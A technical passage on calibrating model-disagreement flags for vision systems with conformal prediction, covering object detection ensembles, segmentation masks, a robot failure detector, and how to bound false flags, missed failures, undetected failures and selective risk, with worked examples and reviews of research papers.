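Three settings, applied before calibration, determine which objects count. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction*, by Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024), gives typical values.

The confidence cut-off removes every box with confidence below 0.5, so it can create a disagreement between detectors whose confidences are nearly equal. If one detector reports a cyclist with confidence 0.51 and another with 0.49, the cyclist counts as found by only one of them. A lower cut-off for the referee, such as 0.2, would avoid this, because a low-confidence box from the referee can still support a high-confidence box from the primary model. But it would also let through more false boxes, so boxes found only by the referee might need a stricter cut-off.

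Duplicate removal is meant to delete repeated boxes around the same object. When two boxes from one detector overlap with an IoU above 0.6, the program keeps only the one with the higher confidence. This can delete a correct box when two people stand close together. Boxes from all the detectors usually go through the same step, so every detector can lose the same person even if every network originally found both people.

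Timans and colleagues paired predicted boxes with reference boxes using Hungarian matching, which finds the best overall one-to-one pairing, and accepted pairs with an IoU of at least 0.5. A prediction with an IoU of 0.45 therefore counts as a miss, and its object is left out of calibration. Excluding the worst-placed boxes makes the remaining errors look smaller. The resulting guarantee applies only to objects that the detector found and placed reasonably well. At run time there are no reference boxes to match, so nobody can tell which objects those are.

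### Objects that every detector misses

If no detector draws a box around an object, the object has no group and no disagreement score. Suppose a labelled test set contains 1,000 objects and the detectors all miss the same 40. A threshold low enough to flag every candidate would send the other 960 to review, but the 40 would still be missing from both the output and the review queue. No threshold on the object score can bring the missed share below 4%, so the calibration has no solution if a team asks for 2%.

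Adding detectors can lower this floor, but probably by less than it would if their misses were independent. If three detectors each missed 10% of objects independently, together they would miss only 0.1%. But real detectors tend to miss the same small, dark or half-hidden objects, much as the two YOLO models in Gupta and Singla's study missed many of the same polyps.

A lower confidence cut-off can also help, because detectors did draw boxes around some missed objects, but with confidence below the cut-off. Flagging the whole image can help a reviewer find others by chance. If the two-wheeler in the street scene triggers a review, the reviewer might also notice a child whom all three detectors missed, but nothing would trigger a review if the child were the only problem.

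*Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models*, by Liu and Mohanty, shows how missed objects can undermine a coverage target on the KITTI driving images. They used one model for each task, CLIPSeg for segmentation and Grounding DINO for detection, both of which take text prompts instead of a fixed list of classes. They estimated uncertainty from a single model's output, in some tests averaged or merged over several runs with dropout (random changes inside the network) or altered images. With a target of 95%, the reported coverage was 94.7% to 95.1% for segmentation, but only 70.4% to 81.3% for detection.

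The paper concludes that the guarantee holds for segmentation while detection needs better scores, but its coverage figures for the two tasks measure different things. For segmentation, "coverage" was the share of pixels with entropy below the threshold, whether or not the predicted class was right. This is an acceptance rate, and a threshold set at the 95th percentile of entropy will accept about 95% of similar pixels however bad the model is. The paper also reports an error rate among accepted pixels, averaged over all thresholds, of between 0.83 and 0.89. Taken at face value, this means that most accepted pixels had the wrong class.

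For detection, an object counted as covered only if a predicted box had the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5, so a missed object could never be covered. Using one ordinary run of the detector, the results were:

| Target | Reported coverage | Coverage divided by target |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60.1% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 67.2% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 70.4% | 0.74 |

The steady ratio suggests that the detector missed about a quarter of the objects and that the threshold came from the detected objects alone. Under the paper's own formula, missed objects get the worst possible score. If they had entered calibration that way, a quarter of the scores would have been at the maximum, all three thresholds would have been the same, and coverage would have been about 75% each time. So the shortfall is probably due to missed objects, which no change to the scores of detected objects would fix. (The rows for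 altered images are best ignored, because one table gives results for them and another says that they produced no valid predictions.)

### Five detectors and one calibrated margin

Timans and colleagues were early to combine disagreement between detectors with conformal calibration. They used five versions of the Faster R-CNN detector with different internal networks and similar accuracy, all trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. For each object, they averaged the five boxes, weighted by confidence, and computed the standard deviation σ of each coordinate. The nonconformity score was the error of the averaged coordinate divided by σ. For a new box, they added a margin of q·σ on either side of each coordinate, where q is the calibrated threshold, so the margin was wider where the detectors disagreed more.

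The spread between detectors was too small to use as an error interval without calibration. In a test on COCO, uncalibrated intervals built from the spread of five detectors contained all four true coordinates for only 21% of objects, against a target of 90%. These intervals averaged about 12 pixels wide, while conformally calibrated intervals of fixed width for a single Faster R-CNN needed about 55 pixels to reach 88%. The five detectors' boxes were therefore much closer to one another than to the reference boxes, as one would expect from models trained on the same images and labels.

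Timans and colleagues compared the ensemble with two methods that need only one detector. One gives every box the same margin in pixels. The other trains extra outputs to predict a low and a high value for each coordinate, then calibrates those values. The results below use a correction that divides the allowed error equally among the four coordinates. BDD100k is a large set of driving images.

| Data | Margin | Coverage, all | Small objects | Large objects | Mean width (pixels) |
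|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Fixed | 94.0% | 99.9% | 86.0% | 103 |
| COCO | Five-detector spread | 93.6% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 91 |
| COCO | Learned range | 93.7% | 99.3% | 87.6% | 91 |
| BDD100k | Fixed | 91.3% | 99.9% | 76.6% | 51 |
| BDD100k | Five-detector spread | 90.8% | 87.4% | 93.0% | 64 |
| BDD100k | Learned range | 90.9% | 97.8% | 80.0% | 52 |

All three methods reached the overall coverage target of 90%, as the theory predicts, but the ensemble spread its errors much more evenly over object sizes. On BDD100k, the fixed margin failed for nearly a quarter of large objects, while the ensemble failed for about 7%. The ensemble's intervals were wider on both BDD100k and Cityscapes, another driving dataset. On Cityscapes they averaged 102 pixels, compared with 85 for the fixed margin. The calibration doesn't guarantee the balance between sizes, because it controls coverage only within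 each class. Coordinates of large boxes naturally vary by more pixels, so a margin proportional to the box's width might achieve part of the same gain without four extra detectors.

Each class has its own threshold, so a misclassified object can get the wrong margin. The method therefore builds a set of possible classes that contains the true one with 99% probability, and uses the widest margin among them. Timans and colleagues multiply 0.99 by 0.90 to get a joint guarantee of 89.1%, which assumes that errors in class and location are independent. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, dispute this assumption because a half-hidden object is harder both to classify and to locate. They show that the same bound holds if correct classification and correct localization tend to occur together. The independence assumption matters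 little in practice, because adding the two error levels, 1% and 10%, gives a guarantee of 89% however the errors are related.

Ries and colleagues also criticise the computation needed to run an ensemble. They use one detector, EfficientDet-d0, with an extra output trained to predict the variance of each box coordinate, so they get the uncertainty from a single run without comparing models. Scaling the margins by this learned uncertainty, instead of keeping them fixed, raised the IoU between the enlarged box and the reference box from 75.0% to 80.4% on KITTI and from 43.2% to 46.2% on BDD100k.

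Their error level of 0.1 applies to each coordinate, so the guarantee for the whole box is only 1 − 4 × 0.1, or 60%. Measured coverage on KITTI was higher, at 75% for fixed margins and 72% for scaled ones. Part of the gain in IoU from scaling may come from this lower coverage. The comparison was with fixed margins, so it doesn't show whether a learned variance is as informative as the spread of five detectors. A learned variance can't do everything that disagreement can, since a second detector may find an object that the first one missed.

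### Calibrating the cut-off along with the boxes

In the work of Timans and colleagues, the confidence cut-off is fixed before calibration, and the guarantee leaves out missed objects. Andéol and colleagues calibrate the cut-off too. They work with one detector at a time, either DETR or YOLOv8, and build on conformal risk control, an extension of split conformal prediction that bounds the average of a chosen loss. Their method goes in sequence:

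1. Choose a confidence cut-off low enough to keep the required number of boxes. The strict version of the loss is 1 if an image has fewer boxes than true objects, and 0 otherwise.
2. With that cut-off in place, choose how far to enlarge the boxes so that they contain the true objects.
3. Also with that cut-off in place, choose how many classes to list for each box.

Reusing the same calibration images for all three steps would normally invalidate the guarantee. The method avoids this by computing two cut-offs. It applies one that keeps slightly more boxes to new images, and uses one that keeps slightly fewer in steps 2 and 3, which leads to wider margins and longer class lists. The average losses for location and class then stay below their chosen levels without a second calibration set.

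Matching can also violate a requirement of conformal risk control, which is that the loss never rises as the settings become more generous. More generous settings keep more boxes, and an extra box can become the nearest match for an object but fit it worse than the previous match did, which raises the loss. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each cut-off with an upper bound that meets the requirement. This restores the guarantee but makes the boxes and class lists somewhat larger.

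The definition of "nearest" turned out to matter enormously. With DETR on COCO and error levels of 5% each for location and class, the best results for each matching rule were:

| Rule for the nearest box | Average growth of a box side | Classes listed per box |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap (generalised IoU) | 29.1 times | 46.8 |
| Smallest margin needed to cover the object | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| Highest probability for the true class | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
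| Mixture of margin and class | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

A list of 44 classes is too long to be useful when COCO has only 80. A matching rule that looks only at location may match a true bicycle to the box of the person riding it, and the class list must then grow until it includes "bicycle". A rule that looks only at class may choose another bicycle on the far side of the image. Pairing boxes from different detectors can produce the same kinds of wrong matches, so a team should check the pairs on example images before attributing disagreement to the models.

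This approach formally removes the floor that missed objects set on the error level. It matches every true object to some box, however far away, and a box enlarged to the size of the image contains everything, so the method can reach any error level as long as each image has at least one box. But if a detector often misses objects, the margins must become very wide, and the user learns little about where the missing objects are.

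The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. With the strict loss and a 2% error level for the number of boxes, the cut-off kept about 26 boxes per image. In one example image, DETR found two zebras correctly and drew a third box around both. Andéol and colleagues trace this to COCO, whose annotators sometimes drew an extra box around a whole group. A second detector trained on COCO could easily repeat the mistake, so the two might agree on it.

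### Several candidate masks for one object

Instance segmentation combines detection and segmentation: the model must find each object and draw a separate mask for it. Models can therefore disagree about what counts as one object. On a satellite image, one setting may merge two neighbouring fields while another separates them correctly. Widening a mask by a rim of pixels, as in the polyp experiments of Mossina and Friedrich, cannot correct this error because it does not separate the merged fields.

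In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation*, Lu, Kluger and colleagues (2026) return several complete masks by running one model at several settings, rather than using separately trained models. The user points at a pixel inside an object, and the method aims to return a set with at least one mask whose IoU with the true mask is above a chosen target. Calibration picks the smallest group of settings that together produce such a mask on enough examples.

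Suppose there are 100 calibration objects and the allowed error is 10%. If one setting gives a good mask for 70 of them, a second setting for another 15 and a third for another 6, the three together succeed on 91, which meets the 90% target. For a new object, the program runs the model at all three settings and removes near-duplicate masks. The user sees one mask if the settings agree and two or three if they disagree. The basic guarantee holds only in the limit of many calibration examples, but Lu and colleagues also provide a finite-sample version. Removing near-duplicates can discard the only mask that met the target, so the guarantee then needs a new IoU limit.

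The same approach could use masks from several models, with the number of distinct masks left serving as a disagreement score. Its error rate would have a floor, as a detector ensemble's does. If 12 of the 100 calibration objects have no good mask at any setting, no choice of settings can succeed on 90. Lu and colleagues advise users in this case to accept a higher error rate, lower the IoU target or add more candidates. The guarantee still doesn't cover objects that nobody points at, because every calibration example starts from a pixel inside a true object.

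## Choosing which error rate to bound and setting the threshold

A supplier might describe its product as "a 95% conformal flag". The phrase doesn't specify which rate stays below 5%, and there are at least four candidates:

- false-flag rate = flagged acceptable outputs / all acceptable outputs
- missed-failure rate = accepted failures / all failures
- undetected-failure rate = accepted failures / all outputs
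- selective risk = accepted failures / all accepted outputs

The difference is large. Take a calibration set of 1,000 labelled images, drawn at random from the images the system will process. The primary model fails on 60 of them and produces acceptable outputs for the other 940. A limit of 5% then has these consequences:

| Rate held at 5% | Limit on accepted failures in the calibration set |
|---|---|
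| False-flag rate | none |
| Missed-failure rate | 2 of 60 |
| Undetected-failure rate | 49 of 60 |
| Selective risk | depends on how many outputs the system accepts |

The word "coverage" adds to the confusion because papers on selective prediction, such as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), often use it to mean the acceptance rate, as Liu and Mohanty did for segmentation.

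### Bounding false flags

To keep the false-flag rate at or below 5%, we set the threshold at the kth smallest disagreement score among the 940 acceptable outputs, where the usual formula gives k = ⌈941 × 0.95⌉ = 894. The system flags every output that scores above this threshold. By the rank argument, a new acceptable output scores above it with probability 47/941, just under 5%.

This rule needs labels only to confirm that the 940 outputs are acceptable. It doesn't use the 60 failures, so the flag could miss all of them.

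A version that needs no labels uses all 1,000 calibration scores. Here k = ⌈1,001 × 0.95⌉ = 951, and the system flags everything above the 951st smallest score. The bound applies to the share of all outputs that the system flags. Only 49 calibration images lie above this threshold, so even a perfect disagreement score would leave 11 of the 60 failures unflagged. The system would still flag about 5% of outputs from a primary model that never failed.

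Fonea, Peles and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Models in Atomistic Simulations*, use such a threshold outside computer vision. They trained 25 neural networks to predict the forces on atoms and set the threshold so that disagreement exceeded it on 2.5% of data similar to the training data. Raw disagreement rose with the size of the forces. Networks trained on sodium at 2,000 kelvin disagreed less on sodium at 300 kelvin than on the hot sodium. Yet they predicted the forces in the cold sodium worse than networks trained at 300 kelvin did. A threshold on raw disagreement would therefore have missed the unfamiliar cold sodium. Dividing the disagreement by the typical size of the predicted forces made it a more useful signal.

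### A robot failure detector calibrated on successes

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, bound only the false alarm rate. Their detector monitors a robot arm whose controller plans its next movements from camera images and a written instruction. They run the original controller alongside four copies with small random changes to their weights. The disagreement score is the variance between the five sets of planned movements, averaged over a short time window. The score for a whole run is the highest value reached during it.

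Lee and Har calibrated the detector on successful runs only. With 50 runs and α = 0.05, k = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, so the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the 49th smallest of the 50 scores. For a physical robot they had 20 successful runs, so the threshold was the highest of the 20 scores. Using only successful runs avoids having to collect enough failed ones, which can be expensive and dangerous. But, as they state, the guarantee then covers only false alarms during successful runs under familiar conditions.

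Across 12 sets of simulated tasks with changed positions, scenes or objects, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) was 0.760. The missed-failure and false-alarm rates therefore added up to 48% on average, and to 77% on the hardest set. For the physical robot, which had to pick up a cup of an unfamiliar colour, the sum was 35%. These results are compatible with the 5% guarantee because the conditions had changed and the calibration never limited missed failures.

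### Bounding missed failures

The same calculation on the 60 failures bounds the missed-failure rate at 10%. The threshold is the jth smallest of their disagreement scores, where j = ⌊0.1 × 61⌋ = 6 and the brackets mean "round down". The system flags every output whose score is at or above this threshold. A new failure goes unflagged only if its score ranks among the lowest 6 of the 61 failures, which happens with probability 6/61, or 9.8%.

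Calibrating on only one class is an established variation on conformal methods. For example, *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) includes it as an option in a method for selecting candidates from a large pool.

The minimum sizes for a calibration set now apply to the failures alone, so a bound of 5% needs at least 19 failures and a bound of 1% at least 99. If 6% of outputs fail, finding 99 failures takes about 1,650 labelled images. Adding old failures from a complaints file would be quicker, but they must resemble future failures. If an earlier disagreement flag caught most of them, their scores will be unusually high. The threshold will then be too high, and the system will miss more failures than the bound allows.

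This bound does not limit false flags. If a handful of failures are shared errors with very low disagreement, the 6th smallest score may be lower than those of most acceptable outputs.

### Bounding undetected failures

The undetected-failure rate counts accepted failures as a share of all outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a rule for it. Their method works for any loss that has a known maximum B and never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The rule is to choose the least strict threshold for which

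(sum of the losses on the n calibration images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here the loss is 1 if an image is an accepted failure and 0 otherwise, so B = 1. For a limit of 1%, the condition is (accepted failures + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.01. At most 9 failures can be accepted, so the threshold is the 10th smallest disagreement score among the failures. The system flags every image with a score at or above it.

The extra 1 is there because the new image has no label. The proof goes like this:

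1. Imagine that someone has labelled the new image too. Among all 1,001 images, choose the least strict threshold that accepts at most 10 failures.
2. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. The probability that it is one of the accepted failures is therefore at most 10/1,001, just under 1%.
3. Since the new image's label is really unknown, assume the worst, that it is an accepted failure. This leaves room for only 9 in the calibration set.
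4. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the imagined one. A stricter threshold can't turn a flagged output into an accepted one, so the bound still holds.

The rule needs a random sample of all outputs, so that failures appear in their natural proportion. The models can score the sampled images without labels. Experts can then label the images in order of rising disagreement and stop at the 10th failure, because labels for the remaining images would not change the threshold.

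The loss can also take values between 0 and 1. A team could set the loss to 1 − Dice for each accepted mask and to 0 for each flagged mask, and would then not need to define a failure. With a limit of 5%, the losses of the accepted calibration masks could total at most about 49. Good masks also count toward this limit, since 800 masks with a Dice of 0.95 contribute 40.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit the average share of polyp pixels missing from the mask. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 10%, the missing share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must therefore have exceeded 10%, although some of that variation comes from the 781 test images. Like the coverage guarantee, this guarantee applies to the average over calibration sets.

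The rule may also be slightly stricter than necessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) presents a way to improve valid rules of this type while keeping the bound, assuming only that the data are exchangeable.

In the example, a 1% limit on the undetected-failure rate is looser than a 10% limit on the missed-failure rate. The 1% limit lets the system accept 9 of the 60 failures, or 15%, while the 10% limit lets it accept only 5. If the primary model failed on just 5 of the 1,000 images, the system could meet the 1% limit without flagging anything, because (5 + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.01.

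The cost in reviews depends on how well disagreement separates failures from acceptable outputs. Suppose the scores in the example lead to these results:

| Rule | Failures accepted | Acceptable outputs accepted | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-flag rate ≤ 5% | 14 | 894 | 92 |
| Undetected-failure rate ≤ 1% | 9 | 791 | 200 |
| Missed-failure rate ≤ 10% | 5 | 395 | 600 |

### Why selective risk is harder to bound

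Selective risk is probably the most natural error rate to bound for someone who uses accepted outputs without checking them. If the system accepts 800 outputs and 9 are failures, selective risk is 9/800, or about 1.1%.

A stricter threshold can raise selective risk, because the number of accepted outputs can fall proportionally faster than the number of accepted failures. In the table, moving from 800 accepted images to 400 removes 4 failures and 396 acceptable outputs, so selective risk rises from 9/800 (1.1%) to 5/400 (1.3%). If 4 of the 100 images with the lowest disagreement are shared errors, accepting only those 100 would raise it to 4%.

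The algebra shows the same thing. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the following loss has an average of zero or less:

- 0 for a flagged output
- 1 − α for an accepted failure
- −α for an accepted acceptable output

If a stricter threshold flags an acceptable output, that output's loss rises from −α to 0. This violates the main condition of conformal risk control, that the loss never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some losses that violate this condition, their rule gives an average loss close to the maximum B, whatever the limit α.

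The same problem occurs with the pixels of a single mask. In *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction*, Mossina and Friedrich (2025) shrink a predicted mask to a region that the system accepts, and treat the rest as uncertain. They limit the number of wrong pixels in the accepted region divided by the size of the original mask. The original size is fixed, so this share cannot rise as the region shrinks. They avoid dividing by the size of the accepted region because the share could then rise.

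In one experiment on polyp images, the goal was to keep wrong pixels to at most 1% of the original mask's size in 90% of images. Without calibration, only 16.5% of images met that limit. Using pixel confidence to shrink the masks raised this to 92.6%, but the accepted regions were on average only 53% as large as the original masks. Because the limit is relative to the original mask's size, a tiny accepted region can meet it even when every pixel in the region is wrong. One example had such a region, with a selective risk of 100%.

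In *Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation*, Dai, Luo and Li (2025) apply conformal risk control to the share of marked pixels that lie outside a brain tumour, so they divide by the size of a region that changes with the threshold. They state that this share never rises as more pixels are marked, but it usually does, because the added pixels are the ones the model is less sure about. The average share over ten random splits stayed below the chosen limit of 25%, so the thresholds worked on that dataset, but the theorem they cite does not guarantee this.

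One way around the problem is to replace the loss with an upper bound that never rises, as Andéol and colleagues did for detectors. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the worst loss at the given threshold or any stricter one, and note that this works well only if the loss rarely changes direction. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees for a limited list of candidate thresholds when the calibration set is large compared with the list. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases its guarantee on stability, which roughly means that adding one more example should not change the result much. Two older methods are easier to apply to a flag.

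### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The starting assumption is that the threshold is unsafe, and the system can use it only if the calibration data give strong evidence against that assumption. For selective risk, the method works as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, choose a list of thresholds, a limit α for selective risk and a probability δ of being wrong.
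2. For each threshold, count the accepted calibration outputs and the failures among them.
3. Compute a p-value, the probability of seeing so few failures if the true selective risk were α. With independent images, this comes from the binomial distribution, like the probability of getting few heads in a series of coin tosses.
4. Keep the thresholds with small enough p-values, after correcting for the number of tests.

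Suppose a team had chosen four thresholds in advance, with α = 2.5% and δ = 10%. On the example's calibration set, they give these results:

| Outputs accepted | Failures among them | Selective risk | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 908 | 14 | 1.5% | 0.034 |
| 800 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.005 |
| 400 | 5 | 1.3% | 0.065 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 0.89 |

The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of tests, so each p-value must be at most 0.1/4 = 0.025. Only the threshold that accepts 800 outputs passes. The threshold that accepts 400 has a selective risk of about half the limit, but 400 outputs are too few to bring its p-value down to 0.025.

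Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division by testing thresholds in an order chosen in advance, each at the full 10%, and stopping at the first one that doesn't pass. If the team starts with the threshold that accepts 800 outputs and then tests the one that accepts 908, both pass, and the system can use the looser one, which saves 108 reviews per 1,000 images. If the team starts with the strictest threshold, the first test fails and the procedure ends without a usable threshold. The order therefore matters a lot and is best chosen using a separate set of images. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

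The choice of p-value matters too. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) includes a short version of the algorithm that uses a more general p-value, based on Hoeffding's inequality. For 800 accepted outputs and 9 failures, this p-value is exp(−2 × 800 × (0.025 − 0.01125)²), or about 0.74. The exact binomial p-value is 0.005, so the same data would fail the Hoeffding test and easily pass the binomial one.

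This guarantee differs in form from the bounds on the other three rates. With probability of at least 90% over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold's true selective risk is at most 2.5%. A hospital that will calibrate once and use the threshold for a year may prefer this to a bound that holds only on average over calibration sets. The method requires a safety margin, and it assumes that images are independent, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

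Learn then Test can also bound several rates at once by using the largest of a threshold's p-values for the separate rates. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on small photographs. Their system had to reject at most 5% of images of familiar kinds, and its prediction sets for accepted images had to miss the true class at most 1% of the time. With 8,000 calibration images, it met both limits in about 90% of random splits, as intended for δ = 10%. It also rejected more than 99% of images from an unfamiliar collection.

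### Conformal selection for a batch of images

Jin and Candès designed their method for problems such as choosing a shortlist of promising drugs. It bounds the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the selected candidates. In flagging, selecting a candidate means accepting an output, and an error is a failed output that was accepted.

In one of their datasets, only 3% of the molecules were active against an HIV target. They built prediction sets with 90% coverage and selected the molecules whose set contained only the label "active". Although the coverage was valid, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. With 99% coverage, the share was still above 35%.

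Their method can be adapted to a flag that processes m new images together:

1. For each new image, count the calibration failures with lower disagreement. Add 1 and divide by n + 1, which is 1,001 in the example. The result is the image's conformal p-value.
2. Sort the new images by p-value, from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest number k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most q × k/m, where q is the limit on the false discovery rate.
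4. Accept those k images and flag the rest.

Step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of handling many tests at once. Here, multiplying the p-value by m estimates how many failures the system would accept, and the procedure requires this estimate to be at most a share q of the number of accepted images.

Suppose a batch of 1,000 new images follows the same pattern as the calibration set, and q is 2%. For the image with the 908th lowest disagreement, 14 calibration failures have lower scores, so its p-value is 15/1,001, or 0.015. This is below the limit for k = 908, which is 0.02 × 0.908, or about 0.018, so the system accepts at least 908 images. Learn then Test was stricter with the same data because its guarantee has to hold for at least 90% of calibration sets.

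The batch size changes the meaning of this guarantee. If the system accepts nothing from a batch, that batch's share of errors counts as 0. With a batch of one image, the false discovery rate is therefore the probability that the image is an accepted failure, which is the undetected-failure rate. With m = 1 and q = 1%, conformal selection also uses the same threshold as conformal risk control, accepting an image only if at most 9 calibration failures have lower disagreement. Conformal selection therefore doesn't bound selective risk when a system handles images one at a time. In large batches where the system nearly always accepts many images, the false discovery rate is close to the selective risk.

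Because the method needs a batch of images, it is also unsuitable for live video. The threshold depends on the other images in the batch, so the system could accept a scan on Monday and flag an identical scan on Tuesday. A hospital that processes the day's scans overnight could probably tolerate this.

*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) explains how different cut-offs on the same p-values control different error rates. A stricter cut-off can limit the probability of accepting even one failure. In a batch of 20 images, accepting only those with a p-value of at most 0.05/20 keeps this probability below 5%. With 1,000 calibration images, this means accepting an image only if at most one calibration failure has lower disagreement.

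*Conformal Alignment* (2024) applies conformal selection to radiology reports written by an AI model. A second, simpler model predicts whether each report will match an expert's, and the system releases the reports whose predicted score is above a cut-off. In one run the cut-off was 0.592, and the system withheld a report that scored 0.194 and had misjudged the size of the heart. Model disagreement could be one input to such a predictor. One weakness is that the method must divide the labelled examples between training the predictor and calibration. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) shows how to use all of them for both.

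*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends selection to errors that vary in size, such as 1 − Dice. It treats the total error over all accepted outputs and the error per accepted output as separate targets, which roughly correspond to the undetected-failure rate and selective risk, respectively.

### Ties when few models vote

The calculations so far assume that all scores differ. That is reasonable for 1 − Dice between two non-empty masks, but not for a simple vote. Suppose two referees each either agree or disagree with the primary model, and the 1,000 images divide like this:

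| Referees that disagree | Acceptable outputs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 870 | 15 |
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 |

For a false-flag limit of 5%, the 894th smallest score is 1, so the system flags only images on which both referees disagree. It then has a false-flag rate of 20/940, or 2.1%, and catches 25 of the 60 failures. Flagging images with one disagreement as well would raise the false-flag rate to 7.4%, which is over the limit.

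The effect on the missed-failure rule is worse. The threshold is the 6th smallest score among the failures, which is 0. The system flags every score at or above the threshold, so it flags every image. The same happens with an undetected-failure rate of 1%, because the 10th smallest score is also 0. If the code flagged only scores above the threshold, the system would accept all 15 failures with a score of 0, and the missed-failure rate would be 25%, despite the bound of 10%.

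Jin and Candès break ties at random. A simple way is to add a tiny random number to the score of every calibration and new image. The system can then flag some images with a given vote and accept others. For a missed-failure rate of 10%, it would accept about three eighths of the images on which both referees agree. This restores the exact rate, but it is hard to explain to a doctor why the system flagged only one of two scans with the same vote. It is usually better to break ties with a more detailed measure chosen before calibration, such as the pixel variance between the models.

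### Targets that flag everything

Some targets are impossible with the available data. With 60 failures, no output can be accepted if the missed-failure bound is below 1/61, or about 1.6%. With 1,000 images, the same is true if the undetected-failure bound is below 1/1,001. Conformal risk control then uses its strictest setting and flags every output, so the guarantee still holds but the flag is useless. Learn then Test returns no threshold, and the team has to decide what the system should do.

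An error limit that the calibration set is only just large enough to support can be almost as bad as an impossible one. *Anatomically-Aware Conformal Prediction for Medical Image Segmentation with Random Walks* (Gaillochet, Desrosiers and Lombaert, 2026) used conformal risk control to limit the share of an organ's pixels missing from a mask to 5%. This limit requires at least 19 calibration images, and the paper used 20. The formula requires (total loss + 1)/21 ≤ 0.05, so the losses on all 20 images could add up to at most 0.05. The calibrated masks therefore had to miss no more than 0.25% of the organ's pixels on average.

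To keep the error rate within a 5% limit, the standard method marked far too much of the image. For the right chamber of the heart in MRI scans, calibration lowered Dice from 0.83 to 0.11. With a 10% limit, Dice fell only to 0.60. Gaillochet and colleagues improved the pixel scores by sharing information between similar parts of the image, which raised Dice at the 5% limit to 0.50. A flag calibrated on as few images would have a similar problem, sending nearly everything to review.

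Errors that the models share can make a target impractical, however much labeled data the team has. If 3% of all outputs are failures on which the models agree completely, the system can only meet a 1% target for undetected failures by flagging most of the outputs with complete agreement, including good ones. The team then needs a better model to check against or a looser target.

### Review capacity and the cost of a miss

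Reviewers' time often sets the first limit. If a clinic can check 100 images out of every 1,000, the label-free rule can keep the expected workload within that limit. With k = ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901, the system flags about 10% of images. The team can then use labelled images to estimate how many failures go undetected at this threshold. If that number is unacceptable, setting a lower error target won't solve the problem, because the system would flag more images than reviewers can check.

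Where review capacity is flexible, the choice can depend on how many extra reviews it is worth doing to catch one more failure. In the example, moving from the false-flag rule to the undetected-failure rule adds 108 reviews and catches 5 more failures, or about 22 reviews per extra failure. Moving from there to the missed-failure rule adds another 400 reviews and catches 4 more, or 100 reviews per extra failure. The undetected-failure rule is therefore the best of the three if catching a failure is worth between about 22 and 100 reviews. The false-flag rule is better below that range, and the missed-failure rule is better above it. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see, which is optimistic.

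The choice of error rate also depends on the type of harm. A screening programme that must find nearly every bad mask needs a bound on missed failures. A factory that pays for each faulty part it ships might prefer a bound on undetected failures, because its losses are proportional to that rate. Selective risk is the relevant rate when people rely on accepted outputs without checking them.

A team can combine the bounds on missed and undetected failures by using the stricter of the two thresholds, because neither rate can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. A bound on false flags instead limits how strict the threshold can be. In the example, no threshold calibrated by these rules meets both a 5% bound on false flags and a 10% bound on missed failures. A better disagreement score could make both possible, but a different calibration formula could not.

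Like any other tuning, this comparison of costs has to use images outside the final calibration set. Learn then Test relaxes this requirement because its guarantee holds simultaneously for all the thresholds that pass, so a team can choose the one with the fewest flags without weakening the guarantee. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends this approach with simultaneous bounds on selective risk, the acceptance rate and the net benefit after review costs. These bounds hold even when the thresholds were chosen from a list using the same data.

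## Using disagreement inside prediction sets

The rules in the last section set a threshold on the disagreement score. Disagreement can also be part of the nonconformity score. For example, Timans and colleagues widened box margins where their five detectors differed. Calibration then gives every pixel, object or image a prediction set, and the system flags an output if its set is empty, holds several labels or is too wide.

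### Dividing the score by disagreement

Take a pixel with nonconformity score s(x, y) = 1 − p(y), where p(y) is the average probability that several models give to label y. Let V(x) be the models' disagreement at that pixel, and let a(x) be a positive function of it, such as 1 + λV(x) with λ ≥ 0. The scaled score is s(x, y)/a(x). If q is the usual k-th smallest scaled score on the calibration set, the prediction set contains every label y with

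s(x, y) ≤ q · a(x)

The right-hand side is larger where the models disagree more, so more labels get in.

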